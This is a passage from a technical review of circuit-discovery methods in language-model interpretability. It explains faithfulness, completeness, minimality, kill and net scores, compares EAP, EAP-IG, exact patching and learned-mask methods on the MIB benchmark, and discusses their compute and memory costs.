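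Marks and colleagues built an automatic pipeline on this idea. From the Pile, a large public dataset, they kept the places where Pythia-70M predicted the next token correctly and with high confidence. They excluded cases where the model could have copied the answer from an earlier repetition. They then represented each prediction in several ways, including by the model's activations, the estimated effects of the model's features, and the weight gradients. For the gradients, they compressed each one to 30,000 numbers and clustered 100,000 predictions. They then searched for a sparse feature circuit for each cluster, setting ablated features to zero because there were no corrupted prompts.

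This produced thousands of circuits, but Marks and colleagues had no quantitative test for them and describe evaluating them as an open problem. Inspection showed that a single cluster can involve more than one mechanism. In a cluster where the model predicts "to" before a verb, the circuit had separate routes for phrases such as "They were excited to" and phrases such as "They asked us to", and these routes joined only at the output.

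Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that ordinary methods can also merge mechanisms without any sign of it in the scores. They used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of the edges of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and names the contents of one box.

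| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit worked on both tasks, so high faithfulness is no evidence that a circuit contains a single mechanism. Only 43% of the mixed circuit's edges were also in the addition circuit, which was the same size. The addition circuit therefore contained many edges that were unnecessary for addition, so a circuit of that size could also include a second mechanism.

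Prompts for the same task can differ in this way too. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as an IOI sentence with three people instead of two, and found a circuit for each. They then tested whether each circuit worked on another variant about as well as that variant's own circuit, allowing for noise. Across three models, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for seven. One-way transfer may mean that one mechanism includes the other, so only the seven are strong evidence of separate mechanisms.

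To fix this, they group the prompts before searching for circuits. For each prompt, they compute EAP-IG scores and mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. They compress these marks to 20 numbers per prompt, cluster the prompts, and find a circuit for each cluster. They treat prompts as sharing a mechanism if they depend on the same edges, whereas Michaud and colleagues compared changes to the weights.

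Rai and colleagues compared their clusters with random groups of prompts. When they mixed different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, and its circuit worked on similar prompts, whereas circuits from the random groups worked on prompts from all the tasks. Within a single task, the clusters separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other variant. The clusters' circuits also split clearly by variant in four of these pairs, compared with two pairs for the random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of clusters within a task to the known number of variants, because the automatic criterion produced too many.

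## Testing a circuit: faithfulness, completeness, minimality and specificity

Every search method returns a subgraph, even for a behaviour that no small subgraph explains. To judge the result, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, the circuit itself, or parts of it, and compare the output with the full model's.

### Faithfulness on a common scale

Most recent studies normalise faithfulness, so that tasks with different metrics share one scale. Mueller and colleagues use the formula

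f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average metric, M is the full model, and C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated. The empty circuit, ∅, is the model with everything ablated. If the replacement activations come from corrupted prompts, the empty circuit is the model run on those prompts.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model and −4 for the empty circuit, because the corrupted prompts have the opposite answer. A circuit with a logit difference of 3 has a faithfulness of (3 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.875, and one that matches the full model's average scores 1.

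Faithfulness scores above 1 occur when the circuit leaves out components that oppose the answer. If ablating the negative name movers raises the logit difference from 4 to 6, and the baseline is −4, a circuit with every other component scores 10/8 = 1.25. This circuit does the task better than the full model, so it doesn't accurately reproduce the model's behavior.

The ratio also becomes unstable when the full model and the empty circuit score about the same. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, search for circuits that explain the answer to a single prompt, where this happens often. On one multiple-choice question, their metric was −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 for the corrupted one and 0.10 for the circuit. All three values are close to zero, yet the faithfulness is about 2.2. They propose a bounded score instead:

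NDF(C) = 1 − min( |m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(∅)|, 1 )

When f is between 0 and 1, this normalised deviation faithfulness equals f. As f rises above 1, the score falls, so the circuit at 1.25 gets 0.75 and the one at 2.2 gets 0. The drawback is that a circuit that doubles the effect and one that destroys it both score 0.

Averages can also hide prompts where the circuit and the model disagree. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. With mean ablation, the IOI circuit found by hand had a faithfulness of 0.956. It predicted the same name as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of IOI prompts wrong, so these disagreements barely affect the average.

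Mistakes tend to be close calls that a small disturbance could flip, but the gap between mistakes and right answers remained when Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with equally close right answers. Much of the missing computation was in heads outside the circuit. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the circuit raised the share of mistakes it reproduced on new prompts from 14% to 75%, while agreement on the right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

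### Completeness

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, side by side and needs only one of them. C₁ alone is faithful, but an explanation of the model should include both. Their test removes the same set of components K from the circuit and from the model, then compares the average logit differences F:

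incompleteness(K) = |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

The circuit is complete if this gap is small for every subset K of the circuit. In the example, if C and K are both C₁, removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still does the task with C₂, so the gap is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Removing ten random sets, or whole classes of heads such as all the name movers, gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The gap of 3.09 appeared only when a greedy search built K one component at a time to maximize the gap. That search also distinguished poorly between circuits. It found similarly large gaps in a simplified circuit without the backup and negative name movers, even though random sets had shown that circuit to be less complete.

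Since a sample of sets may miss the ones that matter, Chen and colleagues remove the whole circuit at once and measure what the rest of the model can still do. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* puts this on the same scale as faithfulness:

completeness(C) = (m(M ∖ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The best score is 0. If removing the circuit from the earlier example leaves a logit difference of −2, the score is (−2 + 4)/8 = 0.25, so a quarter of the behaviour survives. Computing this score amounts to running Wang and colleagues' test on a single set, K = C.

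Chen and colleagues show that faithfulness and completeness can require different edges. If either of two inputs is enough for a component, a faithful circuit needs only one of them, but a complete circuit needs both. If the component needs both inputs, a faithful circuit must include both, but a complete circuit needs only one.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests circuits of 20 neurons on 16 short story prompts. The circuit's faithfulness was at least 0.95 on 14 of the prompts. Removing the circuit cut the target word's probability to a fifth or less of its original value on only 11 prompts, and the paper attributes this shortfall to redundant pathways.

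### Minimality

Wang and colleagues count a component v as necessary if there is some set K in the rest of the circuit for which removing v as well makes a difference:

minimality(v) = |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

The set K accounts for redundancy. If a circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, removing a component of one copy has no effect until the other copy is removed. Every head in the IOI circuit passed the test, since removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value. The test is lenient because the researcher can choose a different K for each head.

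Many later studies report only the share of edges in the circuit. That shows how small the circuit is, but not whether it needs every edge.

### Statistical tests of the circuit hypothesis

These measures have no natural passing mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned three ideal properties into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the reverse. They allowed a range of 40% to 60%.
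- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should change the score more than removing a useless edge does. To obtain useless edges, they added random paths to the circuit and removed one edge from each. An edge should have a larger effect than 90% of these.

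Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. The two in transformers compiled from known programs passed all three tests. The circuit for copying repeated text, from a small trained model, passed independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the Greater-Than circuit's could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. This is consistent with ACDC, which had kept only about a quarter of the Greater-Than edges.

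Failing the equivalence test can mean little, since a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail however small the difference. A pass can also be uninformative, because the equivalence and independence tests both treat the circuit as ideal unless the data show otherwise, so with too little data they would pass a poor circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

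Another test compares a circuit with random circuits, and it is harder to pass when the random circuits are larger. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used random sets of the same size as its circuits, and all 75 circuits beat all 100 sets. Shi and colleagues used larger random circuits and found that the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges.

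Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But when the removed activations were replaced with corrupted ones, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than corrupting the entire model. This did not happen when they were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

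### One number for all circuit sizes

Most methods rank edges and can produce a circuit of any size. To compare methods without choosing a size, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. They join the points with straight lines and compute two areas, where k is the share of edges and runs from 0 to 1:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

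The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, so CPR rewards finding what helps with the task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. The best value is 0, so CMD rewards matching the model. The 2025 competition reported these metrics as average faithfulness and average distance.

The ten sizes are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the areas are computed on a linear one, so the step from 50% to 100% of the edges covers half of the axis. A random ranking typically has a faithfulness near 0 with half of the edges and exactly 1 with all of them, because the circuit is then the whole model. This step alone adds 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25 to its area, and random rankings scored 0.25 to 0.32 on the benchmark. The range from 0.1% to 1%, which contains the circuits people might hope to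 understand, adds only 0.009 even if every circuit in it is perfect.

The other problem is that circuits can overshoot the model's logit difference. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so Matryoshka Attribution's CPR of 5.6 requires circuits with logit differences far above the model's. Arora and colleagues, who developed that method, point out both problems.

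### Compactness, kill, net and the circuit recognition score

Arora and colleagues' alternative, compactness, measures how small a circuit can be and still choose the right answer. It replaces the logit difference with accuracy A(k), the share of prompts on which a circuit of size k prefers the clean prompt's answer to the corrupted prompt's. It then averages the accuracy over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale:

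compactness = Σ (log k_(i+1) − log k_i) · (A(k_i) + A(k_(i+1)))/2, divided by (log k_n − log k_1)

With the benchmark's ten sizes, the step from 50% to 100% counts for 10% of the total, and the range from 0.1% to 1% counts for a third. Overshoot earns no credit because accuracy cannot exceed 1. But accuracy also misses partial effects. A circuit that raises the logit difference from −4 to −1 gets no credit, and one that reaches 0.1 gets the same credit as one that reaches 4.

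A method's CPR and compactness results can conflict. Arora and colleagues found that masks trained for a single circuit size did well on CPR but had lower compactness than attribution patching. Training the masks with a stronger sparsity penalty improved compactness but lowered CPR.

*Slaying the Hydra* adds two measures that remove the circuit instead of isolating it. Kill measures how much the model needs the circuit:

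kill(C) = (m(M) − m(M ∖ C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Kill is 1 minus the normalised completeness score, so the circuit whose removal leaves a logit difference of −2 has a kill of 0.75. Faithfulness and kill can rank methods differently. Matryoshka Attribution beat the default version of JuntaLearner on faithfulness in 8 of 15 model-task combinations, but lost on kill in 12. Each method did better on the test that resembles its training.

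A circuit can also have a high kill because it contains heads that the model needs for almost everything. Net subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

net(C) = min(1, kill(C)) − average over other tasks j of max(0, kill_j(C))

Suppose removing an IOI circuit gives a kill of 0.9 on IOI and of 0.5, 0.3, 0 and −0.2 on four other tasks. The negative value counts as 0, so that improvement on one task cannot offset damage to another. The average damage is therefore 0.2, and the net is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. In Qwen3-1.7B, ranking heads by signed EAP-IG scores matched the strongest methods on kill for four of five tasks, but the net was negative on three because the same heads ranked highly for many tasks.

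The net score depends on which other tasks the researcher includes. One of the tasks in *Slaying the Hydra* is copying repeated text. The IOI circuit found by hand contains induction heads, which help with such copying, so even a correct IOI circuit should lose some points.

The circuit recognition score (CRS) measures how early a curve rises as the circuit grows. It applies to faithfulness, kill or net:

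CRS(h) = Σ w_j · min(1, h(ℓ_j)) / Σ w_j

Here h(ℓ_j) is the curve's value at circuit size ℓ_j, and w_j is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale. *Slaying the Hydra* compares two faithfulness curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One rises from the smallest circuits onwards. The other stays at zero until the circuit has about 1% of the components, then overshoots. Higher is better in every row of the table:

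| Measure | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The late curve scores better on CPR and CMD, while the early curve scores much better on CRS. But CRS does not penalise overshoot. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 3 at every size up to half the edges, its CRS would be perfect, but its CMD would be about 1.5, twice as bad as a random ranking's.

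## Choosing a method: agreement with manual and exact patching, benchmark scores and cost

Researchers have compared search methods by how well they recover a known circuit, how closely their scores match exact patching, and how well their circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. The methods that do best on one test often do worse than others on another, and some of the best results require far more compute or memory than most researchers have.

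### Recovering circuits that people found by hand

In 2023, researchers usually tested an algorithm by comparing its output with a circuit that people had already found manually. Conmy and colleagues treated this as a classification problem, in which each edge of the graph either belongs to the manual circuit or does not. At a given threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of the manual circuit's edges that the algorithm keeps, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. Plotting the two rates against each other across thresholds gives a ROC curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect ranking of edges and about 0.5 for a random one.

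ACDC's 68-edge circuit for the year task is one point on an ROC curve, with a true-positive rate of 26% and a false-positive rate of 0.

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with subnetwork probing, which learns masks, and with head importance scores, a gradient-based ranking that Michel and colleagues developed for pruning. ACDC did better overall, although its results depended heavily on the metric and the type of ablation. Syed and colleagues then found that EAP had a larger area under the ROC curve than the earlier methods, on average across tasks.

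A method can have a large area under the ROC curve and still find a poor circuit, because almost all edges lie outside the manual circuit. In GPT-2 small, the reconstructed IOI circuit has 1,041 of roughly 32,500 edges. Keeping 90% of those 1,041 edges and 5% of the rest looks like a good point on the ROC curve, but the resulting circuit would contain 937 correct edges and about 1,570 wrong ones.

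The manual circuits are also a weak standard. Wang and colleagues described classes of heads and the routes between them, so someone had to convert that description into a list of edges, and the resulting 1,041 edges are a lot for 26 heads. Shi and colleagues showed that both the IOI circuit and the year circuit contain edges that contribute little, so an algorithm is penalized for correctly leaving them out. Wang and colleagues also didn't search the MLP blocks, so an algorithm may be penalized for finding an important MLP edge.

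### Models with known circuits

One way to avoid the problem is to build a model whose circuit is known in advance. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two models compiled with Tracr, which turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. But compiled weights look little like trained ones. The models in InterpBench are closer to ordinary transformers because they were trained by gradient descent to compute the answer along a prescribed circuit.

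Arad and colleagues list InterpBench scores for several gradient methods, measured as the area under the ROC curve over edges. The table also gives each method's average distance from the full model (CMD) on ordinary trained models, where lower is better. The averages cover eleven combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction as one task.

| Method | InterpBench | Average CMD |
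|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| EAP, corrupted prompts | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.09 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs has the best CMD but recovers the known circuit less well than plain EAP. EAP with mean ablation recovers it better than either, but its CMD is more than twice as high. Part of that gap comes from the benchmark's use of corrupted prompts. Even so, a researcher who chose a method by its InterpBench score alone would not choose the one that does best on trained models.

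### Agreement with exact patching

EAP and its variants estimate the effect of patching each edge, so comparing the estimates with the true effects seems a natural test. Syed and colleagues found an R² of 0.27 on the docstring task, so the estimates explained about a quarter of the variance in the true effects. Hanna and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between EAP-IG's scores and exact patching, although its advantage over EAP was limited to roughly the 50 highest-ranked edges.

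Exact patching doesn't always give the best circuits, so a circuit's quality depends on more than accurate scores. In Arad and colleagues' figures for average faithfulness (CPR, where higher is better), exact edge patching beat EAP-IG for GPT-2 small on IOI, by 2.30 to 1.85. With Qwen-2.5 it lost, by 1.21 to 1.63 on IOI and by 0.85 to 1.16 on multiple-choice questions.

Arora and colleagues tested exact patching of whole nodes in both directions. Corrupting one node at a time in a clean run gave an average CPR of 1.15 across twelve combinations of model and task. Two methods that only estimate effects did better, using a single backward pass per prompt. AttnLRP, a relevance method that also passes relevance through attention scores, averaged 1.32, and expected gradients, which takes the gradient at one random point between the corrupted and clean input, averaged 1.31. Restoring one node at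 a time in a corrupted run gave only 0.28, about the same as a random ordering of nodes. This would be expected if the tasks need many nodes at once, because restoring any one of them would then achieve almost nothing.

The likely reason for this result is that an exact score measures the effect of changing one component while everything else stays intact, whereas a circuit has to run with nearly everything else ablated. Expected gradients and EAP-IG take their gradients in partly corrupted runs, which are closer to a circuit's operating conditions. A few errors at the top of the ranking also matter more than thousands of small ones further down, but a correlation over all edges barely reflects this.

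Exact patching looks better when the circuit contains only attention heads. In *Slaying the Hydra*, ranking heads by their exact signed effects did better on average than EAP, EAP-IG and Matryoshka Attribution on faithfulness, on damage when the circuit is removed (kill), and on that damage minus the harm to other tasks (net). The comparison by Arora and colleagues suggests why the results differ. Rankings from strong and weak methods agreed fairly well on the heads but clearly disagreed on the MLP blocks, so the choice of method matters more when the circuit includes MLP blocks.

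None of these rankings is a ground truth. The appendix of *Slaying the Hydra* says the same of the five rankings it compares, and adds that if anything counts as ground truth, it is how the circuits perform.

### How the MIB benchmark is built

MIB, the shared benchmark introduced in 2025, tests performance directly. Its circuit track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The tasks are:

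- IOI
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions whose answer is already in the prompt, such as the colour of a box that the question has just described
- school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in an easy and a hard set

The benchmark includes a model-task pair only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right, which leaves twelve pairs. Each prompt has a fixed corrupted counterpart, and every test replaces activations on edges outside the circuit with those from the counterpart. Entrants upload either one file of scores or nine circuits, ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the graph. The leaderboard scores submissions on a private test set, whose IOI sentences use names and objects absent from the public data.

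The private set makes it harder to tune a method to the test, but some of the sets are small. The multiple-choice task has 110 training questions and 50 private test questions, so small differences in its scores mean little. Results also vary with the random seed. Arora and colleagues trained the node version of their method three times on each combination of task and model. On hard science questions with Llama, the run they used for their main results scored 2.99, while the three runs averaged 2.50.

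### Scores for gradient, node and mask methods

The table gives average scores for the baseline methods listed by Arad and colleagues, over the same eleven combinations as before.

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 1.30 | 0.09 |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.59 | – |
| Integrated gradients on nodes | 0.89 | – |

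On average, EAP-IG scores much better than EAP on CPR but only slightly better on CMD. EAP clearly failed in one case, Qwen-2.5 on IOI, where its CPR was 0.26 and its CMD 0.15, compared with 1.63 and 0.02 for EAP-IG. On the hard science questions, EAP had the lower (better) CMD. When the goal is to match the model, EAP is often good enough, and the extra passes of EAP-IG mainly protect against an occasional bad result.

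Node circuits have low scores in the table partly because the benchmark ran integrated gradients on them with only five steps. When Arora and colleagues used ten, the average CPR for nodes on the validation data rose from 0.82 to 1.30. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, it rose from 0.25, the score of a random order, to 1.37. Thirty steps gave no further improvement. For edges, doubling the steps raised the average only from 1.56 to 1.61. Nodes also did best of all the baselines on Llama's multiple-choice questions, scoring 1.87 against 1.05 for EAP-IG on edges.

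Uniform gradient sampling, which learns a mask for every edge, has CPR values close to 1. In Arora and colleagues' validation figures, it scored 0.96 on IOI with GPT-2 small, 0.98 on IOI with Qwen-2.5, and 1.08 on multiple-choice questions with Qwen-2.5. EAP-IG scored higher on all three, but that is a poor reason to reject uniform gradient sampling, because a circuit that matched the model would also score about 1.

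Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track of the benchmark's 2025 competition. The entry by Nikankin and colleagues had a CMD of 0.08 or less on every model-task combination it covered except Llama on multiple-choice questions, where its CMD was 0.45 and EAP-IG's was 0.14. The ensembles by Mondorf and colleagues covered only GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, so nobody knows whether they help on the two larger models.

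### The leaderboard in late 2026

The edge version of Matryoshka Attribution took first place on the MIB leaderboard in September 2026 with a score of 5.6. Arora and colleagues report that its lead over the runner-up ranged from 46% to 343% across the twelve combinations, so the lead does not depend on a single task.

It does depend on CPR. The next table shows the edge methods that the same paper compared on validation data. Compactness measures how often circuits of all sizes favor the right answer, with extra weight on small circuits.

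| Edge method | CPR | Compactness | Backward passes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, five steps | 1.56 | 0.93 | 500–5,000 |
| Expected gradients | 1.59 | 0.94 | 100–1,000 |
| Edge Pruning at one sparsity | 2.53 | 0.56 | 5,000 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 6.59 | 0.83 | 5,000 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, favouring small circuits | 6.29 | 0.92 | 5,000 |

The default version of the leading method is worse than EAP-IG at finding small circuits that choose the right answer. The version in the last row, which draws its training budgets on a logarithmic scale, performs about as well as EAP-IG. Edge Pruning's compactness is low partly because the run targeted a single sparsity.

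The main challenge came a month later from *Slaying the Hydra*, which ran its own method, JuntaLearner, on the public test data. The comparison used node circuits for both methods. Averaged over the twelve combinations, JuntaLearner had a CMD of 0.24 and Matryoshka Attribution had 0.92, which is worse than the 0.72 for random edge rankings because of overshoot. JuntaLearner also led on kill and net. Matryoshka Attribution kept its lead on CPR, and its faithfulness rose earlier as the circuits grew, an advantage unrelated to overshoot.

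The edge baselines on the same benchmark still imitate the model more closely than JuntaLearner's node rankings, with an average CMD of 0.07 to 0.09, about a third of JuntaLearner's. There is also less evidence for JuntaLearner than for the older methods. Each combination had one training run, and the kill and net scores used as few as 17 prompt pairs on some tasks. These scores also exclude the MLP blocks, because on IOI in GPT-2 small, corrupting the first MLP block alone destroys task performance and makes all circuits look equally necessary.

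A second comparison in *Slaying the Hydra* used only attention heads and ran five tasks on each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives averages that favour small circuits, and higher scores are better. The JuntaLearner results use one fixed configuration per model.

| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net | Lowest net on any task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
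| Exact patching, signed | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP, signed | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| Exact patching, absolute | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

Plain EAP beats EAP-IG here, though EAP-IG wins in MIB's edge-level results. EAP-IG loses most on the net score, because its top heads recur across tasks. For exact patching, signed scores beat absolute scores by a wide margin, so someone who wants to switch off a behaviour should rank by signed score whatever the method.

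### How many passes each method needs

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,592,881 edges under the same counting rule used for GPT-2 small, which has 32,491. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a head in layer L can read from 1 + 33L earlier outputs.

- Heads receive 32 × 3 × (1 + 33L) edges in layer L. Over all layers, that makes 96 × 16,400 = 1,574,400.
- MLP blocks receive 33 × (1 + 2 + … + 32) = 17,424.
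- The output receives 1,057.

The model has about seven times as many heads as GPT-2 small and 49 times as many edges. Patching the edges one by one on 100 prompt pairs would take 159 million forward passes. EAP takes 200 forward and 100 backward passes for the same prompts, however many edges there are. EAP-IG with five steps takes about 700 forward and 500 backward passes.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, exact patching of Llama's 1,024 heads took 97 minutes on the slowest task. At that speed, patching each of the model's edges once would take about 105 days. ACDC can skip many edges, but even if that made it ten times faster, finding the circuit for one behaviour at one threshold would take more than a week.

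Exact patching is still a reasonable choice for finding heads alone, especially in a small model. It takes one pass per head per prompt, which for 100 prompts is 14,400 passes in GPT-2 small and 102,400 in Llama-3.1-8B. The number of passes JuntaLearner needs depends on the number of training steps, sets of heads drawn at each step and prompts, not on the number of heads in the model. On Llama it trained in 14 to 16 minutes. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, where exact patching takes seconds to minutes, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower and its circuits were no better on average.

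Mask training is slow when each circuit size needs its own mask. Arora and colleagues estimate that sweeping their two node-mask baselines over many sparsities took about 50 times as much compute as their own method. Uniform gradient sampling used between 7,000 and 114,000 training sequences per task. But learning one ranking for all sizes took 500 backward passes for nodes and 5,000 for edges, and EAP-IG with five steps on 1,000 prompts also takes 5,000. Exact patching of the nodes in the benchmark's models took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes.

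These totals exclude tuning. EAP has almost nothing to tune, while learned masks need at least a learning rate and often a sparsity setting. The search behind JuntaLearner's results covered 572 training runs. A single untuned run on the benchmark still did well, but a new user will probably need more than one.

### Memory

The number of passes a method needs is a poor predictor of its memory use, which is often the tighter limit. To score or mask edges, a program has to keep every component's output instead of a single running sum. In Llama-3.1-8B, that means 1,057 outputs of 4,096 numbers each at every token. At 16 bits per number, these outputs take about 430 megabytes for a 50-token prompt, so a batch of ten such prompts needs more than 4 gigabytes on top of the model.

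Training edge masks takes more memory. The model has 3,105 receiving inputs (a query, key and value for every head, one for every MLP block and one for the output), and each has its own blend of the earlier outputs, which adds 1.3 gigabytes per prompt. The program must also store the outputs from the corrupted run and the values needed for the backward pass. The 1.6 million mask values take up only a few megabytes.

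This is why Bhaskar and colleagues needed 32 Nvidia H100 processors, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, to run Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B. If we counted only passes, the method would seem to need far less hardware.

Arad and colleagues report scores for exact edge patching and EAP with optimal ablation only on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, and Arora and colleagues report scores for uniform gradient sampling only on the same two models. The missing scores may only mean that nobody tried the other models, but the methods with missing scores are mostly those that take the most compute or memory.

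Nodes avoid most of this, because a program can blend a component's output once and add it to the running sum as usual, so node rankings are the practical option for learned masks on a single processor. Finer units raise the number of scores again. Arora and colleagues also applied their method to individual MLP neurons at each token in Llama-3.1-8B. They used the Adam optimiser, which takes three times as much memory for the scores as plain gradient descent. On nodes, the two did about equally well.

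### How far the methods reach

The largest search over edges seems to be the 2024 one on CodeLlama-13B. Most newer comparisons stop at 8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B is the largest model in both MIB and *Slaying the Hydra*. Work that drops the edge graph has gone further, computing corrected attribution scores for neurons in Qwen3-32B and attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neither method produces a full circuit of heads and MLP blocks, and both models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

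Faster hardware will not make every circuit search practical. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied many formal versions of the search problem on multi-layer perceptrons and proved that many are intractable, meaning that no known algorithm solves them in a reasonable time on every network. Many remain intractable when the network or the circuit is small in some respect, and many are hard even to approximate with a guaranteed error. Some more modest questions are tractable.

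These are worst-case results, so a trained model may be much easier to search than the networks in the proofs. But they explain why every practical method is a heuristic that may miss a smaller or more faithful circuit. They also make empirical comparisons more important, since no theory shows which method to trust.

In practice, the choice often depends on what software is available. EAP and EAP-IG are ready to use in CircuitKIT and in MIB's public code, which runs them on all four of the benchmark's models. With these tools, it is reasonable to start with EAP or EAP-IG, check the highest-scoring components by exact patching, and train a ranking only if the circuits are unfaithful or too large. The table compares the main options. "Per prompt" means for each pair of clean and corrupted prompts.

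| Method | Passes | Memory | Strengths | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Up to one forward per edge, per prompt | Low, since it tests one edge at a time | Tests each edge in the circuit that remains | Too slow beyond small models; result depends on threshold and order |
| Exact patching of heads | One forward per head, per prompt | Low | Simple; strong on heads when ranked by sign | Misses self-repair; too slow for edges |
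| EAP | Two forward, one backward per prompt | One stored vector per component and token | Fast, with almost nothing to tune | Occasional collapse, as with Qwen-2.5 on IOI |
| EAP-IG, five steps | About seven forward, five backward per prompt | Same as EAP | Most reliable of the fast edge methods on MIB | Shares many heads between tasks |
| Information flow routes | One forward per prompt | Low | Needs no corrupted prompts | Close to random on MIB |
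| Edge Pruning | Thousands of training steps for each circuit size | Very high, with a separate input for every receiver | Accounts for edges jointly; ran on 13 billion parameters | Needs tuning; one size per run |
| Matryoshka Attribution | About 5,000 training steps for edges, 500 for nodes | High for edges, low for nodes | Highest CPR; one run covers every size | Overshoots the model, so CMD is poor |
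| JuntaLearner | Fixed number of training steps, whatever the number of heads | Low, with one score per head | Leads on kill and net; fast on large models | No edges; slower than exact patching on small models |

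## Checking that a circuit holds up: sensitivity, new inputs and worst cases

Most scores used to compare search methods come from one set of prompts and one way of ablating. A small change to either can turn a good score into a bad one, and a second search can return different edges.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind every faithfulness score:

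- the units of the graph
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to remove the signal from a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model

They compared seven earlier circuit studies, and no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. The original test, which gave 87%, replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with an average, and did the same for the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit does not use them. The table shows the results of Miller and colleagues' variations on this test.

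| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Use corrupted activations instead of averages | Lower for heads; no significant change for edges |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the giver first | Higher than for sentences that name the giver second |

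Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so the test in the first row matches their hypothesis best. But on that test, the circuit usually scores higher than the full model.

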